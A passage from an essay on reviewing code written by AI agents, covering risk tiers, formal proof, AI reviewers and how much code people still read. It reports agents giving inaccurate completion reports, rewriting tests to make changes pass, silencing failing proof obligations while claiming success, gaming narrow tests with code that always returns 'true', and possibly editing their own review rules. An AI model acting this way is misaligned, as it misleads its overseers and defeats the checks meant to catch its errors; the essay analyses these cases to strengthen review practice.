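The project drew up these tiers after real failures. In one, an agent added a field to a data structure and reported that it had updated every place where the program creates that structure. It had missed two places, where the new field silently took the value zero, and nobody looked for them because the team had believed the report. The project's remedy is to run a text search for every such place after an agent says it has finished. The search takes seconds and doesn't rely on the agent's assessment of its own work.

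The same caution applies to choosing a tier for a change, because "this only affects documentation" and "no change in behaviour" are also claims about completeness. If a team lets an agent's description decide how closely people check a change, a wrong description removes the check that might have exposed the error. The inference-sim standard records three failures but gives no figures on whether the tiers have prevented others.

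Kamalı and colleagues propose a more elaborate system as a vision of how review might work. Before a reviewer opens a change, one agent estimates how likely it is to introduce a fault, based on past defects in the affected files and how often people edit them. The agent explains its estimate and reports low confidence when there is little history. Another agent traces which other parts of the system depend on the changed code, and a third runs the code and records what happens.

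These findings then help to choose the reviewer. Developers can tell the recommendation tool to favour expertise for critical modules and spreading knowledge for less critical ones. Reviewing a low-risk change can then teach someone about an unfamiliar part of the system, a benefit that would be lost if the change were merged automatically. People still make the final decision to merge.

When a team lets software sort its changes by risk, as Meta does with a system called RADAR, errors in the software's predictions can put changes in the wrong tier.

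### Four changes at the online shop

For example, the online shop from earlier could start with the four tiers below, though another shop might reasonably divide changes differently.

| Change | Tier | Evidence before merging | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt word in the setup guide for new engineers | Automatic | Only documentation files differ, and the guide still builds | Nobody, though a colleague reads a sample each week |
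| Combine two copies of the code that formats addresses | One reader | The existing tests pass unedited, and old and new code give the same output for a large sample of stored addresses | An engineer who knows the address code and didn't request the change |
| Split each stored address into street, town and postcode | Owner and rehearsal | A trial run on a copy of the data, a comparison of records before and after, and a tested way to restore them | The engineer responsible for the database |
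| Keep customers logged in for 30 days instead of one | Specialist and second reader | Tests with expired, cancelled and stolen sessions, and a written account of how an attacker might benefit | A security engineer and one other engineer |

Unedited tests matter for the refactoring because an agent that rewrites the tests along with the code can change the code's behaviour and make the tests match, so CI will still pass. Comparing old and new output on real addresses also covers cases that no test includes, such as a flat number in an unusual place.

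The migration needs a trial run because restoring the old code won't repair addresses that the new code has damaged, for example by putting half of a long street name into the town field. The trial run should also show how long the migration takes, since customers will keep placing orders while it runs. The database engineer may not need to read every line if the comparison is thorough, but somebody has to check that the comparison covers the right things.

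The login change may be a single number, about as short as the spelling correction, and a reviewer could read it in seconds. The security engineer would spend nearly all of the 45 minutes thinking about stolen phones and shared computers, where a thief would now have a month to look through somebody's orders.

### When a change is not what it looks like

Suppose an agent notices that the shop has two nearly identical functions for fetching an order, one used by customer pages and the other by staff pages. The agent combines them and describes the change as a refactoring that removes duplicate code. But only the customer version checked that the order belonged to the person requesting it, and the agent kept the staff version. Now any customer who guesses an order number can read another customer's address.

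Every test passes because each one logs in as the customer who placed the order. The change doesn't touch the login files, so a rule based on files doesn't flag it. It looks like a refactoring but effectively changes permissions. A reviewer who knows why there were two functions, or a test that requests another customer's order, is most likely to catch it.

Kamalı and colleagues describe several similar hypothetical cases. A small edit to a default timeout or a data storage format can affect many modules. An agent reviewing a 50-file refactoring may lose track of an altered interface and call a breaking change safe. In another example, an agent describes an update to authorisation rules as routine business logic. The reviewer-selection tool then picks a general backend engineer instead of a security specialist, and the engineer misses a vulnerability in the update.

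Documentation can mislead in the same way. Correcting a word in the setup guide is harmless, but changing a command that engineers copy and run may not be, particularly if the new command points at the live database. A help page about refunds may make a promise that the shop has to keep.

The lower tiers rely on tests to replace a reader, so a test that cannot fail weakens the check on every later change that depends on it. New tests look safe because they don't alter the product, and most respondents to Rahman's survey would accept them from an AI without further explanation. One respondent stopped just skimming them after finding that AI-generated tests can check nothing of substance while making coverage look perfect.

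Some changes belong to several types. Research that Kamalı and colleagues cite found unrelated work mixed together in 7–20% of sets of changes. If a pull request contains a spelling correction and a login change, the shop can ask for two pull requests or put all of it in the login tier. An agent can split a pull request with little effort, but splitting can hide the risk. Ten small changes may each look routine and together redesign how customers log in, so the shop also needs to assign a tier to a series of related changes as a whole.

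### Who may move a change between tiers

Since the first label may be wrong, a team needs a rule for correcting it. Putting a dangerous change in a lenient tier can cause a production incident, which is much worse than wasting some of a reviewer's time on a harmless change in a strict tier. It therefore makes sense to let anyone, including an agent or an automatic check, move a change to a stricter tier. Only someone who is responsible for that part of the code and didn't request the change should be able to move it to a more lenient one, and they should write down why.

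Code can also change after someone has approved it. An agent fixing a reviewer's small objection may rewrite a neighbouring function too. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes a setting that cancels an approval when someone adds new code to the pull request. GOV.UK's guidance requires authors to dismiss an out-of-date review after rewriting a change's history. It makes an exception for an author who has only moved the change on top of a small piece of newer work and is confident there are no side effects. That confidence is hard to justify when the author is an agent, so a team should sort the change by type again whenever its code changes.

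How well strict tiers work also depends on who can bypass them. GitHub lets a repository's owners and administrators merge a pull request that nobody has approved. Target deliberately uses this power when its own scheme requires fewer approvals than the technical minimum. An agent using an administrator's account might have the same power, so a team should give its agents accounts without it.

People may also ignore the rules. 2i2c's *Merge and Code Review policy* sets different requirements for different kinds of change, with extra ones for running infrastructure, and states that people don't follow all of them strictly. Many tiers and exceptions are harder to remember, which is a reason to have only a few and to let software enforce what it can.

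### What happens to the code nobody reads

People who want a human to understand every change will object that a lenient tier steadily adds to comprehension debt. In the earlier example, 22 changes a day took another route, or 5,280 over a working year of 240 days. Reviewers who later open the login code may find much of the surrounding code unfamiliar.

Reading a random sample is a partial answer. Reading two of the 22 changes a day would take 40 of the team's 360 minutes at the normal pace. This would not keep the team familiar with every change, but it would show whether the tier is working. If readers keep finding permission changes among the supposed refactorings, the team can tighten the rule before there is an incident. The sample has to be random because authors who choose what to show will tend to choose the changes they understand best.

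The strictest tier has a different problem. A security engineer is the right person to review the login change, but whether 30 days is too long depends on what the shop has decided its login must guarantee. If nobody has written that down, she has to work it out from the code she is supposed to be checking.

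## The view that critical code should be verified against stated requirements

The security engineer reviewing the 30-day login could decide faster if the shop had already written down what its login must guarantee. Supporters of verification want teams to write such requirements before the code, at least for critical code paths. The team then trusts the code because of evidence that it meets the requirements, and whether anyone has read it matters less.

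A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a payment function gives the team one person's opinion, which goes out of date when an agent rewrites the function. CI can repeat a test or a proof on every change, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or how tired the reviewers are. In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) add that developers trust a coworker's code partly because they can go back to the coworker, or blame them, if it fails. Developers can't do this with an agent, so Roychoudhury and colleagues want testing, analysis and proof to supply the missing trust.

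Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that development with agents needs enough specification to check whether the code is correct. Agents already produce far more code than such specifications cover. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile large programs, but nobody has proved it correct. De Moura is the chief architect of the proof language Lean, so he has an obvious interest in more people using proof.

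Writing requirements and gathering evidence take time, and few teams would do both for a change as minor as a button's colour. They first have to work out which code is critical enough to justify the effort.

### Finding the critical paths

A team can find its critical code by listing possible harms and working back to their causes. The online shop might decide that it must never charge a customer twice, refund more than a customer paid, lose a paid order or show one customer's address to another. For each harm, engineers ask which functions could cause it, and then which functions supply data to those.

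This search finds the refund page, as expected, but also the shared function that fetches an order, where the agent in the earlier example dropped the ownership check. Someone who asks how a stranger could see an address will reach that function quickly. The method still misses any harm that nobody lists, so the shop should add to its list after every production incident.

Under DO-178C, the guidance for certifying software in aircraft, engineers complete a hazard analysis and a safety assessment before they develop the system. These set the level of each piece of software. According to TASKING's *DO-178C Certification*, a flight control system therefore takes more effort and money than a bathroom smoke detector. Rapita Systems, which like TASKING sells tools for this work, gives the following counts.

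| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* says an objective needs independence if someone who did not produce the item has to verify it, and counts 30 such objectives at level A instead of 33. The counts are crude because one objective can take far more work than another. Still, the total number of objectives rises by only nine between levels C and A, while the number that need independence roughly quadruples. Much of the change in requirements as the possible harm goes from major to catastrophic is therefore in who does the checking.

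The guidance also covers the tools engineers use. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the strictest of its five levels for tools requires roughly as much as certifying level A software. A team following this principle would want evidence about an AI reviewer's error rate before letting it replace a human check on critical code.

A shop doesn't need 71 objectives for its refunds, but it can borrow the idea that possible harm determines how much effort a check gets and how independent it is. It can also keep its critical code small. For example, if six pages each calculate refunds in their own way, the team can send all refunds through one function so that it has only that function to verify.

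### One refund function, checked five ways

Suppose the shop has such a function, which takes an order and a requested amount and either refunds that amount or rejects the request. Let P be what the customer paid for the order, R the total that the shop has already refunded on it, and a the amount requested. The shop requires that the total refunded on an order never fall below zero or exceed what the customer paid, that is, 0 ≤ R ≤ P.

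The simplest check is an example test, which runs the function on one chosen case and compares the result with the expected answer. For a £50 order, the agent writes one test in which a £20 refund should succeed and another in which a £60 refund should fail. These tests would catch a function with no upper limit. But the agent's first version compares each request with the amount paid and ignores earlier refunds. Both tests pass, and a customer who asks for £30 twice gets £60 back. If the agent misunderstood the rule, its tests are unlikely to catch the mistake.

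After a customer does this, an engineer writes a test that requests £30 twice and checks that the second request fails. She runs it on the old code, where it fails, and then on the agent's repair, where it passes. The failure on the old code shows that the test can detect the fault, whereas a test that passes both times may not be checking anything relevant. The repaired function rejects any request above P − R.

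The new test covers only the reported fault. Nobody has tried a refund of −£10, which the function would accept because it is below the limit. The payment company would ignore the negative amount, but the shop's record of refunds would drop to −£10, and the customer could then claim £60 on a £50 order.

A property-based test would find this. The engineer writes the condition 0 ≤ R ≤ P, and a tool generates thousands of random sequences of requests, including requests for zero, negative and enormous amounts, and checks the condition after each request. This kind of test is likely to miss a fault that only one particular input triggers. Suppose the agent left in code that skips the limit for a single test account. If there are ten million possible account numbers, 10,000 random runs have about a one in a thousand chance of hitting that account.

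Static analysis doesn't run the code, so it can follow branches that no test reaches. For example, an analyser might warn that an order paid by gift card has no card payment attached, and that the function will crash when it looks for one. Analysers cover many more situations than tests do, but they usually check only for general faults, such as missing values or numbers too large to store. A general-purpose analyser has no rule for the shop's refund limit, so it would miss both the original mistake and the test-account shortcut. The property-based test is better at checking this requirement, but the shop needs both.

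A formal proof covers every input and the shop's own rule. The corrected function pays only if 0 < a ≤ P − R, and the new total is then R + a. Assume that 0 ≤ R ≤ P before a request:

- If the function refuses, R does not change, so the condition still holds.
- If it pays, R + a is above zero because R is at least zero and a is positive. It is no more than P because a is no more than P − R.

Every order starts with R = 0, so the condition holds after any number of requests. A proof tool checks this argument against the code. It would reject the test-account shortcut, because nothing on that branch keeps a within P − R.

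Even so, this proof doesn't cover every fault. It assumes that requests arrive one at a time, so two simultaneous requests for £30 might both succeed. It also doesn't cover a payment company sending the money to the wrong card. And a function that refuses every refund meets the requirement, since R stays at zero. To rule that out, the shop needs to add a requirement that any request with 0 < a ≤ P − R succeeds and pays exactly a.

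### What agents have proved so far

Proving software correct used to take too much skilled labour for most projects, and agents may be changing that. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote and verified at secunet, a German security company. The July report is the company's account of its own work. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, and wrote in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada designed for analysis. A tool called GNATprove breaks the claim that a program is correct into separate statements called proof obligations, such as "this index never runs past the end of the list", and tries to prove each one. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proofs.

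GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in about 78,000 lines of code. Agents wrote the code behind 44,241 of them, and a person had written the code behind the other 5,039. For a few building blocks, including AES encryption, the tool proved that the code computes the right result. For the newer encryption schemes and the communication protocols, it proved only that the code avoids certain run-time errors, such as reading outside a list.

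One encryption module took roughly six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Philipp estimates the time saving at 20 to 40 times but calls this single comparison illustrative.

Several faults passed every proof. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The opening exchange between the two computers still worked, and the error appeared only when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The tool had not checked the formula because nobody had stated the correct one as a requirement. Published test values exposed another fault, in which an agent wrote an encoder that worked only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. A person also had to catch an agent that silenced failing proof obligations and reported success.

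*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether agents could write whole code bases and prove them correct. Its benchmark contains 43 small software projects with 2,705 specifications. In a bank-ledger example, one specification requires every new account to start with a balance of zero. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting finished 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight.

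GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues count only complete projects as solved because an unproved specification may leave a fault undetected. The agents failed most often on specifications that require an output to account for every relevant input, failing 47.1% of the time. The shop would want this kind of guarantee for its rule against losing paid orders. In five cases an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove, which may be acceptable for a refund function but not for a search engine.

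Results also depend heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model verified 89.2% of 782 programs in Dafny, a language built for verification. On a smaller set of tasks in Verus, which verifies programs in the mainstream language Rust, no model verified more than 31%.

Lean (2026) presents a conversion of zlib, a common compression library, that an AI wrote and proved correct. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) reports an outside test in which an AI agent attacked the program with over 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the compiled Lean code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the part that opens archives, which no theorem covered. It also found a memory fault in the runtime, the supporting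 software that every Lean program relies on. Proof seems to work well where people apply it, but attackers can still target the code it doesn't cover.

### What a reviewer would look at instead

If people stop reading critical code line by line, they need something else to judge. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes evidence-centric inspection, in which a developer asks whether there is enough justification to rely on the code. The developer would look at how the work meets its requirements, the reasons for the main decisions, and what the agent assumed or was unsure about. They would also check whether the agent planned sensibly and was honest about its uncertainty. Inspection would continue after the merge, with agents monitoring the running system for unexpected behaviour.

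For the refund function, a reviewer might get the two requirements, the proof result, the test that failed before the repair, and a note that the proof assumes one request at a time. She could then concentrate on whether that assumption is true. The proposal comes from a vision paper with no experiment. Aleti and colleagues also make trustworthiness depend partly on what the agent discloses, which is a weakness because agents often overstate their success. The proof result should therefore come directly from the proof tool, not from the agent's summary.

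Schmalbach (2026) tested a related idea in *Software Delegation Contracts*. A delegation contract sets out the agent's task, the files and commands it may use, the work and evidence it must return, and how someone will decide whether to accept them. Schmalbach created ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines. In one, the code that decides when a login token expires compared seconds with milliseconds. Two Claude models of different strength did the tasks in 64 runs, some from an ordinary request and some from a contract. Hidden checks then tested whether the work was correct. Some of these checks deliberately broke the program, for instance by removing the code that verifies a token's signature, to see whether the agent's new tests would fail as they should.

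All 64 runs passed, so contracts could not improve correctness. They did change what the agents returned:

| Measure | Ordinary request | Delegation contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that list changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that state known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Reviewers' score for sufficient evidence, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Tokens (units of text the model processes) per run | 20,087 | 22,690 |
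| Seconds per run | 32.7 | 45.2 |

The evidence score rose in 22 of 30 matched pairs and fell in none. Agents wrote about remaining risks only in four extra runs where a template required it, so a team that wants this information should ask for it.

The study doesn't establish that contracts help human reviewers. Claude models produced all 192 reviews, and an assistant from the same model family ran the experiment and drafted the paper. The contract also told agents to supply the kinds of evidence that the reviewers rewarded. The reviewers were slightly more willing to accept work done under a contract, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Schmalbach calls repeating the study with human reviewers the most important next step. The repeat would need tasks hard enough that some of the agents' work is wrong.

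### Developers who don't read the code

Some developers already rely almost entirely on evidence. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks typed computer commands into their parts. The AI assistant Netclaw uses it to decide whether a command matches one a person already approved. If the program misreads a command, Netclaw may run something its user never allowed. Stannard rarely reviews the code, although he says thousands of installations depend on it.

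He gives three reasons why this works. The program has a narrow job and refuses to analyse commands that are too complex. It is quick to check, because thousands of sample commands, many taken from real use, run through it in under a minute. He also owns Netclaw, so he sees mistakes quickly and adds them to the sample commands.

The evidence is better for ordinary use than for attacks. An attacker will look for a command unlike any in the collection, and thousands of ordinary samples show little about how Netclaw would handle one. Stannard doesn't recommend his method widely. He thinks people should read most agent-written code, particularly in applications with user data and secrets, which are hard to verify at a reasonable cost.

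StrongDM, which sells access-control software, has gone further. Its chief technology officer explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) that people on its AI team must neither write nor review code. The team found that ordinary tests weren't enough, because agents could satisfy a narrow test with code that always returned "true". It now writes scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the code base so that the agents don't see them in advance. It runs the agents' software through these scenarios thousands of times an hour, using imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services. The team's measure of success, which it calls satisfaction, is the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user, and a language model helps to judge this.

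Willison (2026) visited the three-person team in October 2025, and in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* he compares the scenarios to an outside testing department. He was surprised that the product managed user permissions, because security software is "the last thing you would expect" from unreviewed code. He also doubts the economics, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use, which Willison calculates as $20,000 a month.

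McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. A satisfaction rate also suits some requirements better than others. A document-sharing feature works well if 999 out of 1,000 people can use it easily, but a permission system has failed if even one run in 1,000 leaves a former employee with access to the payroll. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen runs all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. The team could state "a former employee has no access" as a requirement and try to prove it, at least for its own code.

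The rule also doesn't settle who is responsible for the software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the rule inverts how responsibility for software is assigned and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. A company can still name a responsible person, but that person would have to defend the choice of scenarios instead of the code.

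### When the requirement itself is wrong

All of this evidence depends on the requirements. If the shop's policy is not to refund delivery charges and nobody told the engineers, the proof about the refund function will still hold, but the shop will lose money on every returned parcel.

Supporters reply that people should review the specification. The refund rule fits in a sentence, and a finance manager who can't program could spot the missing delivery charge. The rule also changes less often than the code, so one careful review can cover many rewrites. Philipp (2026) applied this approach fully in a project from November, described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. Agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of verification tools, and the human reviewed only the specifications. After approval, the system blocked the programming agents from editing the specifications, but it could not correct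 errors already in them.

There is little evidence on how well people review specifications, and some of it is discouraging. Ye and colleagues manually reviewed every specification in their benchmark but missed several errors, which agents exposed by formally proving that a specification was impossible to meet or that the sample code violated it. Such proofs can expose a contradiction, but they can't show whether a consistent specification requires the right behavior. Official standards contain mistakes too. In the November project, Philipp found a misplaced bracket in the published definition of an arithmetic operation that proof tools use.

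Missing requirements are probably harder to notice than wrong ones. The refund function that never pays is one example. The compression theorem taken alone is another, because a program that leaves every file at its original size would satisfy it. A reviewer can check for such gaps by trying to think of an unacceptable program that would still meet the specification. If she finds one, the specification needs another requirement to rule it out.

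A proof tool also needs the requirement in a formal language, which the finance manager can't read. Somebody has to translate her sentence, and no tool can check the translation against what she meant. Other requirements can't be translated at all. Philipp notes that no proof obligation expresses whether an interface feels smooth or an architecture is sound. The agents in the July project had copied the same logic for several versions of one scheme. The code passed every check, but the duplication will make it harder to maintain. The report concludes that engineers remain accountable for generated code and must be able to read and explain it, so Philipp supports proof but still keeps part of the older rule.

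Agents can write specifications as well. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub system that studies existing code, writes specifications for it and proves them with almost no human work. On three code bases it produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Some theorems may still describe what the code happens to do instead of what its users need. Only a person who knows the users can tell, and reading 1,200 theorems at five minutes each would take 100 hours.

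## The view that agents should review agents while people supervise

Most code has no specifications, and even good specifications need somebody to check them. Under the fourth proposal, AI reviewers rather than people read every change line by line, and coding agents fix most of the problems the reviewers find. People decide what to build, how the main parts should fit together and what to do when the agents get stuck.

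### What AI reviewers offer

The six reviewers at the online shop could read 18 of the day's 40 changes at their normal pace. An AI reviewer can start on all 40 as soon as they arrive, and if agents submit 80 next year, the shop can run twice as many reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of its review tool, reports an average of about 20 minutes per review. By comparison, human review at He's firm could take days.

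AI reviewers also don't tire. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, notes that a person is least reliable on the thirtieth pull request of the day, when a tool works as well as it did on the first. A programmer can also run an AI reviewer before submitting a change and fix the faults while the task is still fresh, before any colleague spends time on them.

Finding a fault can take less work than writing the code. An agent that writes a refund function has to get every case right, but a reviewer needs only one failing case, such as a negative refund, to show that the function is wrong. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computation the coding agent had used. An earlier AI reviewer had found those faults and people had confirmed them,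 so the test can't show how many faults both reviewers miss.

Anthropic charges $15 to $25 for an average review, so the shop would pay $600 to $1,000 a day for 40 changes, and more if it ran a new review after every revision. Twenty minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour also costs $25, so the shop would save people's attention more than money.

Osmani adds that many teams already depend on AI review without having decided to, because people can't keep up with the volume.

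Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI, which sells coding agents, goes much further. In a clip shown in a talk that AI Engineer published, he argues that code is now free to produce and that people "no longer need to concern themselves with implementation", only with the prompt and the guardrails.

### How an AI reviewer works

Most early AI reviewers read only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. They were fast but often missed how a change affected the rest of the system. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the whole code base and let it run code, the model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI then trained a model specifically for review.

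Access to the whole code base helps a reviewer catch problems like the lost ownership check in the shop's combined order function. From the changed lines alone, the edit looks like it removes duplicate code. A reviewer that can search the code base may look up every caller of the remaining function, find customer pages among them, and notice that nothing there checks who owns the order.

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its tool, describes the process in more detail. When someone opens a pull request, several agents read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. One might suspect that the order function leaks addresses. A verification step then checks each suspicion against what the code does. If another part of the customer page still confirmed ownership, this step should discard the suspicion as a false alarm. The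 tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one on the relevant line with its reasoning.

The tool sorts its findings into three levels of severity: bugs that the author should fix before merging, minor points, and bugs that predate the change. The last group can be valuable because human reviewers rarely study code that a change doesn't touch. During encryption work on the open-source project TrueNAS, the tool found an old bug in neighbouring code that was silently wiping stored encryption keys.

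Teams can adjust all this in an instruction file called REVIEW.md. They can tell the tool to skip generated code, to report only severe and near-certain problems in some folders, or to cite a specific line for every claim about behaviour. The shop could add a rule that every order lookup on a customer page must check ownership. Because the shop's lenient tiers depend on tests, it could also ask for comments on missing tests, which the tool ignores by default. Since the file sits in the code base, a coding agent could edit it and weaken its own review, so changes to the file belong in the strictest tier.

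The tool never approves a change, and by default it never blocks one. A review that crashes or runs out of time doesn't block the merge and doesn't restart by itself. The tool also skips reviews once an organisation reaches its monthly spending limit. A team should look for the message that a review found no problems, because a lack of comments may mean that no review took place.

### Why designers accept missed faults

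An AI reviewer that posted every suspicion would catch more faults, but people would soon stop reading its comments. OpenAI therefore chose to give up some recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer finds) for higher precision (the share of its findings that are correct). Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post a finding only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

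P is the probability that the finding is correct, and S is the cost saved by fixing the fault. V is the cost of having a person check the finding, and F is the further harm from a false alarm, such as lost trust. The rule can be rearranged to say that a finding should be posted when P is greater than (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose that checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 5 minutes. If a bug would take an hour to fix later, the reviewer should report it when it is at least 23% sure. A badly chosen name that would waste two minutes isn't worth a comment even if the reviewer is certain. But if an address leak would take up 100 hours of the shop's time, the reviewer should report even a 1-in-400 chance of one.

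The formula therefore supports a more sensitive setting for critical code than for ordinary code. But it can't be taken too literally, because few engineers would still be reading carefully after 100 false alarms about address leaks. Checking can also take far longer than 10 minutes. In a talk that shares the article's title, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), Trębacz recalls comments that looked wrong until an hour of study showed the reviewer was right.

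OpenAI uses more sensitive checks when it trains coding models, because no person has to read the false alarms. A similar setting might suit reviews that only another agent reads. But that agent may act on a false alarm and change code that was already correct.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies sell their reviewers, and all the figures below are self-reported. OpenAI's figures come from late 2025 and Anthropic's from March 2026.

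| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Changes written entirely by its coding agent that received comments | 36% |
| OpenAI | Comments on those changes that led to an edit | 46% |
| OpenAI | Comments on human-written changes that led to an edit | 53% |
| OpenAI | Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |
| OpenAI | Changes from outside the company that it reviews per day | Over 100,000 |
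| Anthropic | Changes with substantive review comments, before and after the tool | 16%, then 54% |
| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |
| Anthropic | Changes of over 1,000 lines with findings | 84%, with 7.5 issues on average |
| Anthropic | Changes of under 50 lines with findings | 31%, with 0.5 issues on average |

Anthropic's rise from 16% to 54% appears to include the tool's own comments, so it doesn't show that people review more. The figure for incorrect findings may also be too low, because an engineer who ignores a wrong comment may never mark it. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge its reviewer found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. OpenAI's edit rates are a stricter test, and roughly half of the comments led to no edit, though some of those may have been correct but too minor to act on.

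None of these figures measures how many faults the reviewers miss. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, but they don't give a number. Anthropic describes an AI reviewer catching a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken its login. The engineer later said they would not have caught it. The example shows that an AI reviewer can find a serious fault in the kind of short change that people approve quickly, but not how often it does so.

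Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk. In the talk, Trębacz reports that people at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer to verify their code, and might take its thumbs-up as a sign that the code was safe. OpenAI also uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the writer and reviewer may miss the same faults.

### How much reading people keep

Developers who use agents heavily differ widely in how much code they still read themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) began with what four early adopters wrote about their work in 2025.

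Armin Ronacher, who was building production infrastructure, had an AI reviewer check his pull requests but still reviewed every line himself. Mitchell Hashimoto, who described adding a feature to the terminal program Ghostty, always did a final manual review before shipping. If an agent fixed a bug in a way he didn't understand, he removed the fix. But he left some ugly simulation code alone because it wasn't part of the released program. Peter Steinberger, who ran three to eight agents at once, admitted he didn't read most of the code. He watched it scroll past, looked at key parts, clicked through the running product, and concentrated on the system's design.

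All three, and Simon Willison, considered themselves fully responsible for the result. Steinberger answers for code he has not read because he knows how its parts fit together.

Ververs and colleagues then surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about who should do each of 19 tasks. The table shows some answers from the 171 respondents who used coding agents at least monthly.

| Task | Only or mainly a person | Both equally | Only or mainly the agent |
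|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Deciding what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Writing the code and checking it with automatic tools | 15% | 19% | 66% |

Ververs and colleagues classify reviewing as a shared task because the average answer falls in the middle of the scale. But only 28% of respondents wanted to share it equally, and the rest split evenly between leaving it mostly to people and leaving it mostly to agents, so a team could easily contain both groups. Respondents agreed much more about who should make the decision to ship, which matches the proposal that agents should read the code and people should decide whether to ship it.

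The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn groups and their own contacts, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages don't represent developers in general. The percentages also reflect what respondents think should happen, and practice can fall short of that. One respondent said judging an agent's code was so boring and repetitive that "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

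### What should people still review?

Osmani would have people answer for the result, decide whether a change is worth making, review changes whose failure would do serious harm, and consider behaviour that nobody specified. The last is difficult for an AI reviewer because it reads the existing code and may not notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, it might confirm that the shop's login lasts 30 days as requested without asking whether customers share their computers.

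For his own projects, Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests by risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe and reads the dangerous ones carefully. He treats each AI review as "a sensor, not a verdict" and makes every merge decision himself.

Osmani's most extreme example is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reviewing code. He writes detailed plans before the agents start, runs an automatic review before each merge, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani warns teams with many users against copying Chen, because he has no large team to keep informed and no decade-old system to maintain.

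Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, puts more of the work on the code's author, who should test and review changes with agents before submitting them. Authors needn't know every line, but they must understand the risks, the changes in behaviour and any effect on public interfaces. They then ask colleagues about specific decisions, such as whether a new default value could cause a failure the author has missed. If the team trusts its members and its automatic checks, everything else can merge without further review.

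This saves colleagues from searching a long change for the part that matters, but it depends on authors knowing which part that is. The engineer whose agent combined the two order functions would probably have written that the change removed duplicate code and needed no review. Bakker suggests using tools to detect risky changes, such as any change to a public interface, but that rule might not flag the order function.

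Thoughtworks, the consultancy behind Ship/Show/Ask, wants engineers to spend less time inspecting finished code and more time setting limits on what agents can write. Tests written before the code define what the agent must achieve, while type systems and security policies rule out certain mistakes. The shop could have created a data type for orders whose ownership the system has confirmed, and let customer pages accept only that type. The agent's combined function would then have failed to build. When an agent runs into such a limit, an engineer looks at the design instead of commenting on a line of code.

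These three proposals give people different jobs, but all of them need engineers with enough experience to recognise a dangerous change, ask the right question or think of the right limit. An AI reviewer's list of findings is no substitute for that judgement.

### When the agent advises and when it decides

How much evidence a team needs also depends on what happens after the review. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that repairs a failing test. In an assistive arrangement, a developer reads the patch before accepting it. The main questions are whether the patch works and fits the surrounding code, and the developer can notice if it doesn't.

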